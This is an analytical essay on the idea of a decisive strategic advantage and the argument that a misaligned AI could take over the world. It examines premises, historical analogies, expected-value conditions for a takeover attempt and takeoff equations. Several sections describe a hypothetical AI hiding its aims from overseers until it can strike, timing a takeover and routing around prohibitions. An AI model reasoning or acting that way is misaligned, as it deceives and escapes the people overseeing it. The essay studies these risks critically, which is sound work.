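# Decisive Strategic Advantage: The Argument That One AI Could Take Over, and What It Assumes

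## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage, or DSA, is a lead over everyone else so large that its holder could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. The term matters mainly because of one argument about AI. Developers might build an AI system with aims nobody intended, the system might get so far ahead of humanity that nobody could stop it, and it might then use its lead to take over. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, by force or otherwise. The result would be humanity's disempowerment, the lasting loss of its ability to steer its own future.

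States and companies could in principle hold such a lead too, and much recent writing is about them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to neutralise its opponents' defences with little effort. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely share those expectations about the technology but doubt that anyone will be able to keep it under control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes both possibilities in terms from international relations. A state with a decisive advantage could turn anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, into hierarchy, and an AI that escaped control might itself end up at the top of that hierarchy.

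### The notions behind the argument

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to how well they serve some goal. Chess programs and firms are both agents in a limited sense. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only because they help it achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find power, resources and self-preservation useful. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to build the world's tallest tower both need money and need to stay alive until they finish. Amadori and colleagues report the version of the thesis that worries people about AI, that most goals a very capable system might pursue require large amounts of energy and computing infrastructure.

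Rendall and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Some writers use "superintelligence" for a system that beats the brightest individual minds in every domain, while others mean one that surpasses all of humanity combined. The difference matters a lot here, because outthinking any one person is much easier than outthinking several billion people with laboratories and armies.

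The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may be fast (days to months) or slow (years), though writers define these terms differently. Bostrom reserved "slow" for a takeoff lasting many years or decades, while some later authors use it for one lasting months.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or operators intend. This can happen without malice or carelessness, because developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it line by line. They train it with a reward signal, a score that strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, and that score can be misspecified or corrupted. A misspecified reward works as designed but measures something other than what the designers want. For example, a call centre that pays staff for each call they close encourages them to hang up on difficult callers.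 A reward is corrupted when error, outside interference or the system's own actions alter it before it reaches the system. A shop might reasonably measure satisfaction by asking customers to press a smiling or frowning button as they leave, but the results would be false if a salesman repeatedly pressed the smiling button himself.

### From an intelligence explosion to a decisive lead

Most versions of the argument rest on a mechanism proposed by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful about it. The abstract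 opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good addresses the danger only in a proviso, saying that this will be the last invention people need to make as long as the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the proviso deserved more attention. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) criticizes Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequences, and says that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. Vinge also discussed competition, which is missing from Good's passage. He argued that every advance in automation offers such a compelling economic and military edge that a government which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Vinge therefore described a race,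 but not a winner who goes on to rule the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, focused on the risk of extinction. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a series of posts on how anyone might obtain a DSA, Pimpale dates Yudkowsky's warnings from 2001 and credits him with stressing that a self-improving machine might take off in days or even hours. Yudkowsky later coined the phrase "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to halt every competing project, which is more or less a DSA put to benevolent use. He acknowledged his debt to Good and Vinge in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where he, Salamon and colleagues cite both in explaining what their institute exists to prevent.

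*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short essay published in a journal in 2006, considers what kind of world order might result. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is deliberately abstract. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and punish defectors. It may contain any number of people with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thought it more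 likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One route he mentioned was that a single agency gains "a decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, and could then use that lead to keep the others from catching up.

Shulman (2011) explained in military terms how a lead could become decisive. A state with sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years could set off an intelligence explosion, which would speed up the development of all other technology. Its rivals might then be only months behind in time but many technological generations behind in weapons. Shulman thought it much more probable that a gap of many generations would let the leader safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals than that any single generation of technology would decisively beat the one before it. The argument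 has lasted partly because it does not depend on any particular wonder weapon.

Bostrom introduced the term in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether some project will attain such an advantage from the question of whether it will use the advantage to form a singleton.

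In Bostrom's definition, the words "and other" mean that the advantage can come from alliances, secrecy, money or luck as well as technology. The word "enable" makes it a capacity, which its holder may never use. The holder must be able to achieve complete domination, which is much more than being the strongest power. The definition doesn't say how long that domination must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how foreign governments might react to American AI development, defines a DSA as the ability to get one's way in every sphere of power indefinitely, but adds that nobody knows whether this is possible.

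### What a DSA is not

The concept most closely related to a DSA is the singleton, and some people conflate the two. Pimpale, for instance, paraphrases Bostrom as defining a DSA by the ability to create a singleton. In Bostrom's own wording, a DSA is a position that one party holds, while a singleton is a way of organising the whole world, and either can exist without the other. A government might hold a DSA for ten years and do nothing with it. The nations of the world might also form a singleton by merging by consent, or by converging on the same values, without any of them ever having been able to conquer the rest.

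Destruction is easier than domination. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page, domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn, which the power to threaten ruin does not provide. For example, several governments could kill hundreds of millions of people today with nuclear weapons, but none of them can dictate terms to the others, because the others could retaliate with their own.

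Economic weight is also different from a DSA, which depends on who would win a conflict. Wealth can buy an advantage, but it can also lead others to seize the owner's assets. Grace imagines an AI program so useful that all its running copies together out-produce the rest of humanity. The program might still have no strategic advantage, because the copies could be working for thousands of owners with opposed interests, which is how successful technologies usually spread. A project under one owner, meanwhile, does not have to out-produce everybody else. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter, diegocaleiro, argued that controlling a well-chosen fraction of the world economy, such as the main armies, might be enough to win, and that a project that stole efficiently enough could come to dominate in the long run. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that it seemed more likely that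 other parties would seize a dominant firm's productive assets by force than that the firm would get away with taking theirs.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a lower threshold than domination, called a major strategic advantage. It is a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophic risk is one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. An AI system that destroyed both civilisation and itself in an attack would have reached this threshold without ever having a DSA. Such a system need not be superintelligent. Sotala argues that sufficient skill in a few "crucial capabilities", including cyberwarfare, biological warfare and the manipulation of people, could make an otherwise unimpressive system dangerous.

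The lower threshold also affects when a misaligned AI might act. Sotala points out that such an AI would have reason to wait for a DSA, to avoid a failed attempt, only if waiting were safe. Suppose that two AI systems could each reach a DSA with enough preparation. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its overall chance of success is best, even if that chance is slim. A weak system that expects stronger ones to follow might act even sooner, and might seek only its own independence. By this reasoning, the fact that no AI has a DSA is poor evidence of safety, because failed takeover attempts could come first, and some of them could kill a great many people.

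Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. Human organisations may hold back from seizing power because they dislike gambles, fear a split in their own ranks or have moral objections. He argues that a superintelligent system would be less subject to these restraints.

### An advantage over whom, and when?

A DSA is the ability to overcome all opposition, so whether someone has one depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. A single modern infantry division with enough fuel and ammunition would have been unbeatable then, but today there are hundreds of them.

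Every component of the advantage depends on the opponents' capabilities as well as the attacker's. Sotala observes that the skill in biological attack needed to threaten the world depends on how good the world is at biological defence. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that a would-be dominator facing nuclear-armed opponents must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept. Whether it can do so depends on how many warheads the opponents can hide and deliver, and on how much harm it is prepared to bear.

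A statement that an AI system has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is incomplete unless it specifies the opponents and the date. Whether a system has a DSA depends on its opposition as well as its intelligence, though people often treat a DSA as something any sufficiently intelligent system has. The same system might be able to overwhelm a world that had never thought about the problem but fail against one with hardened networks, stockpiled vaccines and comparable AI systems of its own. Christiano guessed in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world as it then was, because nobody had prepared, but would have been quite surprised if that were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. That forecast assumes that people will prepare in the meantime, and they may not.

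### Four hard cases

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom offers this as a loose analogy, saying that the country may have had, or been in a position to achieve, a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened, or carried out, a first strike against any other nation's nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for something similar.

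Commenters under Grace's guide disagreed about whether this would have worked. JoshuaFox argued that dropping a few bombs on Soviet cities in the first year, followed by quick resupply, could have given the United States control of the world. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, that the bombers would have had to get past a respectable air force, and that Stalin would most likely have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third commenter added that keeping control would have been very hard even after a victory. These objections are strong. At least in the early years, the monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence was not yet a DSA under Bostrom's definition, because a handful of bombs could not subdue a continental power. It might have led to one if the United States had built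 up its stockpile in time.

A preventive war also depended on whether the United States was willing to fight one. Proposals for such a war circulated in the American military into the 1950s, but the United States never carried them out. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's reaction to the expected toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each led a few hundred Spaniards against an empire of millions, the Aztec and the Inca respectively, and each won. Small groups with better technology can evidently defeat enormous societies, and JoshuaFox pointed out in the same discussion that it happened twice, which makes a fluke less likely. The other commenters objected that the Spaniards had other advantages. They carried diseases to which they were immune and their enemies were not, and they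 took rulers hostage. Many local rebels also joined them, mistakenly expecting to benefit from the new order, so the figure of a few hundred men leaves out most of the army.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought these facts did not undermine the case, because an AI could have local help as well. A takeover might look from the outside like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge by the end. Bostrom's phrase "technological and other advantages" supports Kokotajlo, since it can include disease and allies as well as weapons. But the conquerors' advantage was regional, held over the Aztecs and the Incas but over nobody in Europe or Asia. It also rested partly on an epidemic that they neither planned nor understood, so they could hardly have known beforehand that they had it. An outcome shows who won, but it is weaker evidence that the winner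 was bound to win, which a cautious agent would need to know before deciding to strike.

A group might be able to kill most people but not to govern anyone. Pimpale describes a biological weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a select few who were immune. The group plainly has a major strategic advantage, but whether it has a decisive one depends on what happens afterwards. If surviving governments kept submarines, bunkers and the will to retaliate, the group would have caused the worst disaster in history without dominating the world. If no organised opponent survived, the group would have no rival, but it would dominate the world only in a weak sense. It could not collect taxes or give orders on a ruined planet, so it would lack the effective control that Bostrom expects of a singleton. Human conquerors usually have a reason to stop short of slaughter, because they want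 subjects. An AI system that could maintain its own power supply and factories would not need subjects, so for it, destroying humanity would come closer to dominating the world.

In the remaining, nonviolent case, the major powers sign a treaty, pool their AI research in one international laboratory (often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics centre) and give it authority to punish any country that builds a competing system. Pimpale counts this as a DSA for the collective leadership of the participating countries. Something similar nearly happened with nuclear technology after the United States proposed the Baruch plan in 1946. The plan would have placed uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes over sanctions against violators. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet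 Union.

Under Bostrom's definition, whether a treaty body has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on who controls the force behind it. A body that can inspect and fine only while its largest members lend it soldiers and money has no DSA over those members. If it could hold them to the treaty against their will, it would have one, and it would probably be a singleton too. The example shows that the holder of a DSA need not be hostile, or even be a single person, state or machine.

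### Should the will to act be part of the definition?

Cases like these led Pimpale to propose a narrower test. An actor has a DSA if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. Pimpale argues that Bostrom's singleton is too vague to check a scenario against, and that an actor able to permanently freeze its rivals' technology while advancing its own would eventually dominate, even after a slow takeoff. The test includes political will because an option that an actor would never take, even in retaliation, is hardly an advantage. By this test, the 99-percent weapon might give a terrorist group a DSA but would not give one to a democracy.

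The proposal is attractive because an analyst can work on whether an actor could halt everyone else's chip production and AI research, while world domination is hard to picture, let alone measure. Some experimental evidence also supports including will. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI language models played the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. In the open-ended games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority, 57 percent to 43, but won none of its contests with other leading models because its opponents expected it not to use the weapons. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 was willing to use them, and its win rate rose to 75 percent.

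The result is limited because a 57-to-43 edge is nowhere near decisive and the players were language models in a game. More importantly, the tournament tested threats, which work only on people who believe them. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which an actor can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. An attacker who relies on surprise does not need a reputation for ruthlessness and might even benefit from a reputation for restraint.

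The narrower definition also has drawbacks. It includes will, which is less stable than ability. An election, a coup or a crisis can change a country's will, so under this definition a country could gain or lose a DSA overnight even though its machines hadn't changed. Observers worried about the danger would want to know about the machines either way. Freezing rivals' technology is also only a stage on the way to domination. Countries that could no longer build advanced AI might govern themselves for a long time, and whether the leader then ruled them would depend on further choices.

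The problem is more serious for misaligned AI. People can agree that a terrorist group has the will to do harm, but whether an AI system would have any will to rule is among the most disputed points in the debate. A definition that includes will would settle that question by choice of words, since anyone who showed that an AI could obtain a DSA in Pimpale's sense would already have shown that it was disposed to use one. Pimpale's definition suits the questions about states and laboratories for which he devised it. Bostrom's works better for the takeover argument because it keeps "the AI could take over" and "the AI would take over" as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

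## The takeover argument, premise by premise

Writers rarely state the takeover argument in full, and no two of them divide it up in quite the same way. For a single AI system, it needs six premises:

1. One AI system gets far ahead of humanity and of every other AI system.
2. Its lead becomes power over everyone else, which makes it a DSA.
3. Its aims conflict with ours.
4. Taking control would serve those aims better than complying would.
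5. The system hides its aims until it can win.
6. Nobody stops it in the meantime.

If all six premises hold, the system takes over and humanity loses control of its future. The first two are about ability and the next two are about motive. The last two cover the period before the system is strong enough to act openly, because by definition nobody can stop a system that already has a DSA.

If any one of the six premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows, but some of the remaining possibilities are still dangerous. If no system gets far ahead, many AI systems of similar strength will exist side by side. None of them could take over alone, though several might do it together. If one system does get far ahead but its intelligence brings it little power, it could give brilliant advice but would still depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to act. Such a system could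 not rule people, but it might kill a great many of them, which is why Sotala set a lower threshold than domination.

If a system with a DSA shared its operators' aims, the operators would effectively have a DSA too, and the danger would come from them. A system whose aims conflicted with theirs, but which could achieve more by complying, would keep working for people, perhaps badly. It might cheat on tasks or flatter its users for years without ever trying to seize power.

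If a misaligned system did not hide its aims, its developers could retrain it or switch it off while they still controlled it. If it hid them but somebody caught it in time, the world would survive that attempt and might learn from it, but another project might build a similar system the following year.

### Published versions

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) extracts eight propositions from Bostrom's book to refute the argument they form. In this argument, a machine that can modify itself will try to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with almost any goal. Machines are easier to improve than brains, so the result is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. The explosion gives the machine a decisive strategic advantage, which it uses to determine the fate of the world. Since its goals are unlikely to match human values, that fate is probably bad.

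Most of the eight propositions concern the speed of growth, which is the part Benthall disputes. Only one is about whether the machine's goals match human values, and a single proposition covers both having a DSA and using it. This version therefore leaves out why a machine would choose to take over and how it would avoid detection. Benthall also notes a background assumption that people, governments and computers are all agents "in contest with each other".

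Matthew Barnett, another critic, supplies much of what is missing. Barnett's "DSA model" has four steps:

1. Developers build an AI agent, or a group of AIs that acts as one, whose ideal world would be a terrible one by human standards.
2. While it is weak, it has reason to lie about its values so that nobody shuts it down.
3. Once it is powerful enough, it suddenly strikes and takes over.
4. Free of constraints, it then reshapes the universe to suit itself, with very bad results for people.

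This version takes the lead for granted and is mostly about motive and timing. Barnett accepts that such systems may exist and may lie, but expects them to trade and compromise under the law instead of striking.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stated the argument in a form that does not require a single dominant system. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

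1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
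4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The words "in aggregate" cover cases where no single system ever has a DSA. Thousands of systems could each take a little power, in different places and for different reasons, and together leave people with almost none. The objection that no AI will get far enough ahead doesn't rule out this version of the takeover argument.

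Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent in May 2022. Someone can find every premise likely and still give the conclusion a fairly low probability. If each of six premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is far more confident. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) is the strongest version of the argument that a major organisation now defends. It puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively, and it argues for each of the six premises at the start of this section. It claims that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence would quickly gain a DSA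 because it would develop technology much faster than people.

On motive, MIRI argues that a useful system has to be persistent, because long, complicated projects keep running into obstacles and only a system that keeps finding ways around them will finish. The chess program Stockfish is persistent in this way, since it adjusts to whatever its opponent tries and keeps playing to win. A system with the same persistence in the real world would treat people who interfered with it as obstacles too. Its goals would probably not be the ones its developers intended, because developers grow AI systems by training and have no reliable way to give them a chosen goal. It would also have a reason to remove even people too weak to fight it, since they might build a second superintelligence with different goals.

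A misaligned superintelligence would, in MIRI's words, "make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". Discovering the misalignment would not be enough to prevent a takeover, because a cautious project that halted would not stop incautious ones from continuing.

The link between usefulness and danger is the strongest part of this case. A critic cannot simply grant that companies will build systems able to run a five-year project and then deny that those systems will pursue anything persistently. The case is weaker on speed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong's copy of *The Problem* objected that it relies on a very fast takeoff. The commenter argued that the likelihood of a takeover would be much more complicated to analyse if people had three years to work with systems of nearly human ability.

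### When would an attempt pay?

The premise that taking control serves the system's aims better than complying is a comparison between a gamble and a safer option. Suppose that the system chooses whatever has the highest expected value. It should then attempt a takeover if

p × V(win) + (1 − p) × V(fail) > V(comply)

Here p is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, and each V is the value it places on an outcome. If the system prefers winning to failing, the condition is equivalent to p > (V(comply) − V(fail)) ÷ (V(win) − V(fail)).

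Suppose winning is worth 100 and failing 0. A system that gets 10 by complying should make the attempt whenever p is above 0.10, while one that gets 99 should do so only when p is above 0.99. Both value winning more than complying, so in a loose sense both have an incentive to seek power, but the second would turn down nearly any gamble. Failure may also be worth less than 0, for instance if the developers would respond by deleting the system. If V(fail) is −100, the system that gets 10 by complying needs p above 0.55.

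V(comply) includes the value of any opportunities the system expects to have later. Suppose again that failing is worth 0, and that the system expects an attempt next year to succeed with probability 0.8. If nobody is likely to retrain or replace it before then, waiting is worth at least 80, so it should not strike today unless p is above 0.80. This is the reasoning behind the premise that the system hides its aims. Good behaviour by a system that expects to grow stronger is therefore weak evidence that it is content.

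In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith breaks the same choice into five factors:

- **Satisfaction** is how much the system values its best option short of takeover.
- **Ambition** is how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Success probability** is its estimate of its chances.
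- **Failure aversion** is how much it dislikes the worlds in which it tries and fails.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies the scheme to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary, and her ambition depends on how much she would value $10 million as a fugitive. Her reluctance to lie and steal is inhibition, and any fear of arrest is failure aversion.

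Inhibition alone can prevent a takeover attempt. If a system's ambition is 100 but its aversion to the necessary crimes subtracts 95, winning is worth only 5 to it, and if complying is worth 10, it will not attempt a takeover even when success is certain. Developers can therefore work on what a system wants, which Carlsmith calls "motivation control", as well as what it is able to do, which he calls "option control". Carlsmith observes that societies combine the two to prevent crime, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

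The calculation applies only to a system that makes choices of this kind. By Carlsmith's account, it must be able to plan, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from planning. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to take over and then use the power. A system that cares only about delivering a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. Carlsmith expects most of these conditions to be met, because companies want assistants that can run experiments or finish a week of programming unaided. The long time horizon is more doubtful, because wanting a system to make money over the next year doesn't give a company a reason to build one that cares about the distant future.

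Most of this detail stops mattering if takeover is very easy. When p is practically 1, the system's aversion to failure barely affects its decision. If the system also has many different routes to takeover, it can probably find one that violates none of its inhibitions. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. When a prohibition rules out one harmful plan, a capable planner moves to the closest plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. Under these conditions, a slight preference for having taken over is enough for the system to attempt it.

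Bostrom describes an AI that must make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if the AI has almost nothing to lose by taking over. The classic arguments rely on that assumption far more than their proponents usually acknowledge. At p = 0.6, with two or three risky routes available, predicting the AI's choice would require knowing in some detail what it values.

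### Why people leave advantages unused

Bostrom listed several reasons why a human organisation with a DSA might not use it to form a singleton. One is that people and governments value additional resources less the more they have. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss to double it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Bostrom thought an AI might instead value every unit of resources equally, in which case both bets would break even and slightly better odds would make them attractive.

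Larks, commenting on Grace's guide, applied the point to the American nuclear monopoly. The United States would probably have declined a gamble with equal chances of global hegemony and destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules might accept such a gamble, because it could gain the resources of the reachable universe.

Many people don't maximise anything, either. They stop when an outcome is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as their role requires. They also know that revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, so they fear taking an irreversible step without precedent. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly and hesitate less.

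Conspirators also have to worry about one another. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Because any of the original hundred could end up shut out, each has good reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI that was a single unified agent would not face this risk, because it would have no factions.

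The last reason is that conquering the world with atomic bombs would have been enormously destructive, even while only one country had them. A government that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without injuring anybody, would be much more tempted. This applies to humans with a DSA as much as to machines.

Bostrom's reasons show only that an AI could lack human restraints, not that it would. He usually writes that a given restraint "need not apply" to artificial agents. Developers already train AI systems to refuse certain requests whatever the benefit, which is an attempt to build in the kind of rule that restrains people. This training may not work on a system far more capable than its trainers, but the system's being artificial doesn't guarantee that the training will fail.

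### Would an AI system want that much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that nobody has established the motive that the argument needs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
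- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is nearly impossible to deny, but it does not imply the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents have more than one goal, and they do not sacrifice all the others for one that money or power would help them achieve.

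Some writers defend the strongest claim by arguing that developers will build misaligned systems. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument works only if developers build systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment.

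The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it for sensible moral reasons. This is a weak test because it shows only that the model can tell which answer is right. As MIRI points out, a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested.

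Other defences are mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible sets of goals. They prove that positions with more options tend to have more power, and that for most sets of goals it is best to keep options open. For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and it values each state differently. Being switched off is the best state in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those four values.

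Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that counting states is unreliable. If developers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could only count sheep in various ways, the theorem would imply that the agent tends to enter the network and stay there. Either this is an easy fix for dangerous AI, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

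An agent also acts on the values it has, regardless of how many other arrangements of those values were possible. A decent person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values that person puts on the four outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but that does not make the person likely to commit any of them. These objections succeed against the theorems because the theorems describe randomly shuffled goals, whereas training selects an AI's goals.

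Carlsmith gives the best reply on behalf of the takeover argument. An AI that can take over the world very easily does not need a strong desire for power. It only needs to see some advantage in having taken over compared with its best alternative, and very weak instrumental convergence is enough for that. A takeover also requires only one system with the wrong values and a DSA, whereas Thorstad's strongest claim is about a wide range of agents.

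The reply is good but incomplete. Thorstad's bank robber was already certain of success, so a high p is not enough to explain why an agent would act. The reply also depends on the system having enough routes to takeover that it can avoid its inhibitions. A wide choice of routes would let it get around prohibitions on particular actions, such as lying or killing, but would not help if it valued people's continued control over their own future, because every route to takeover removes that control. Ordinary competing interests could also be enough to keep a system from attempting a takeover. Carlsmith imagines an agent that wants to make one paperclip and to spend the coming week with its family. If a takeover would mean a month away from home, the agent does better to stay and make the paperclip, even if that leaves it slightly less sure that the paperclip exists.

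The dispute is therefore about what motives training gives a system. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question whether developers can select motives well enough, and borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. A commenter under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* replied that the usual worry is that developers might be able to instil the right motives in principle, but fail to do so by the time they build the first system that is both inclined to attempt a takeover and likely to succeed. Tests on earlier systems would be of limited help, because a system with almost no chance of winning does better by complying under nearly any set of values.

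## Whether one AI system could get far enough ahead

The takeover argument begins by assuming that one AI system gets far ahead of humanity and of every other AI. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on whether one AI or several would come to dominate, argues that the answer depends on how long the leading system needs to build up its power and how long it will be before a second such system appears. With a six-month head start, a leader that needs two weeks faces no competition, while one that needs ten years will face a lot of it.

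### A model of runaway growth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of a takeoff with a short equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. As Benthall points out, Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, so nobody can use the equation to forecast a date. The equation is useful for working out what different assumptions about O and R imply.

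The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. Early on, people do nearly all of the work. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than all of them together. After that, most of the effort comes from the system, so it grows as the system becomes more intelligent.

Suppose that R stays at a constant value k, and that the system does all the work on itself, so that O = I. Then

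dI/dt = I / k

If a system improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, I, then its intelligence grows exponentially, as I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level, t is time, and a larger k means slower growth. Intelligence doubles every 0.69k, which is about seven years if k is ten years and about a week if k is ten days. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, and a fast takeoff also requires a small k.

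Growth is faster still if R falls as the system improves. Bostrom considers a case where a constant human effort has been doubling the system's capability every 18 months, which implies that R has been inversely proportional to its capability. At the crossover, the system starts adding as much effort as the humans do. If R keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable 17.9 months after the crossover. Its capability becomes infinite at 18 months in this calculation, though Bostrom says the system would run into physical limits first.

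Benthall considers the opposite case, in which R rises with I. Let O = aI + b, where b is the outside help, and let R = cI + d, with all four constants positive. Then

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I becomes large, b and d stop mattering and the rate settles at a/c. Growth is then linear rather than explosive, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find by as much as it makes the system better at finding it. If a/c is 5 points a year, the system gains about 5 points a year at both level 1,000 and level 1,000,000.

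Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that a fast takeoff could happen even if R were "moderately increasing", provided that O grew quickly enough. There are also many possibilities between linear and exponential growth. For example, if O = I and R rises only with the square root of I, then I grows with the square of time.

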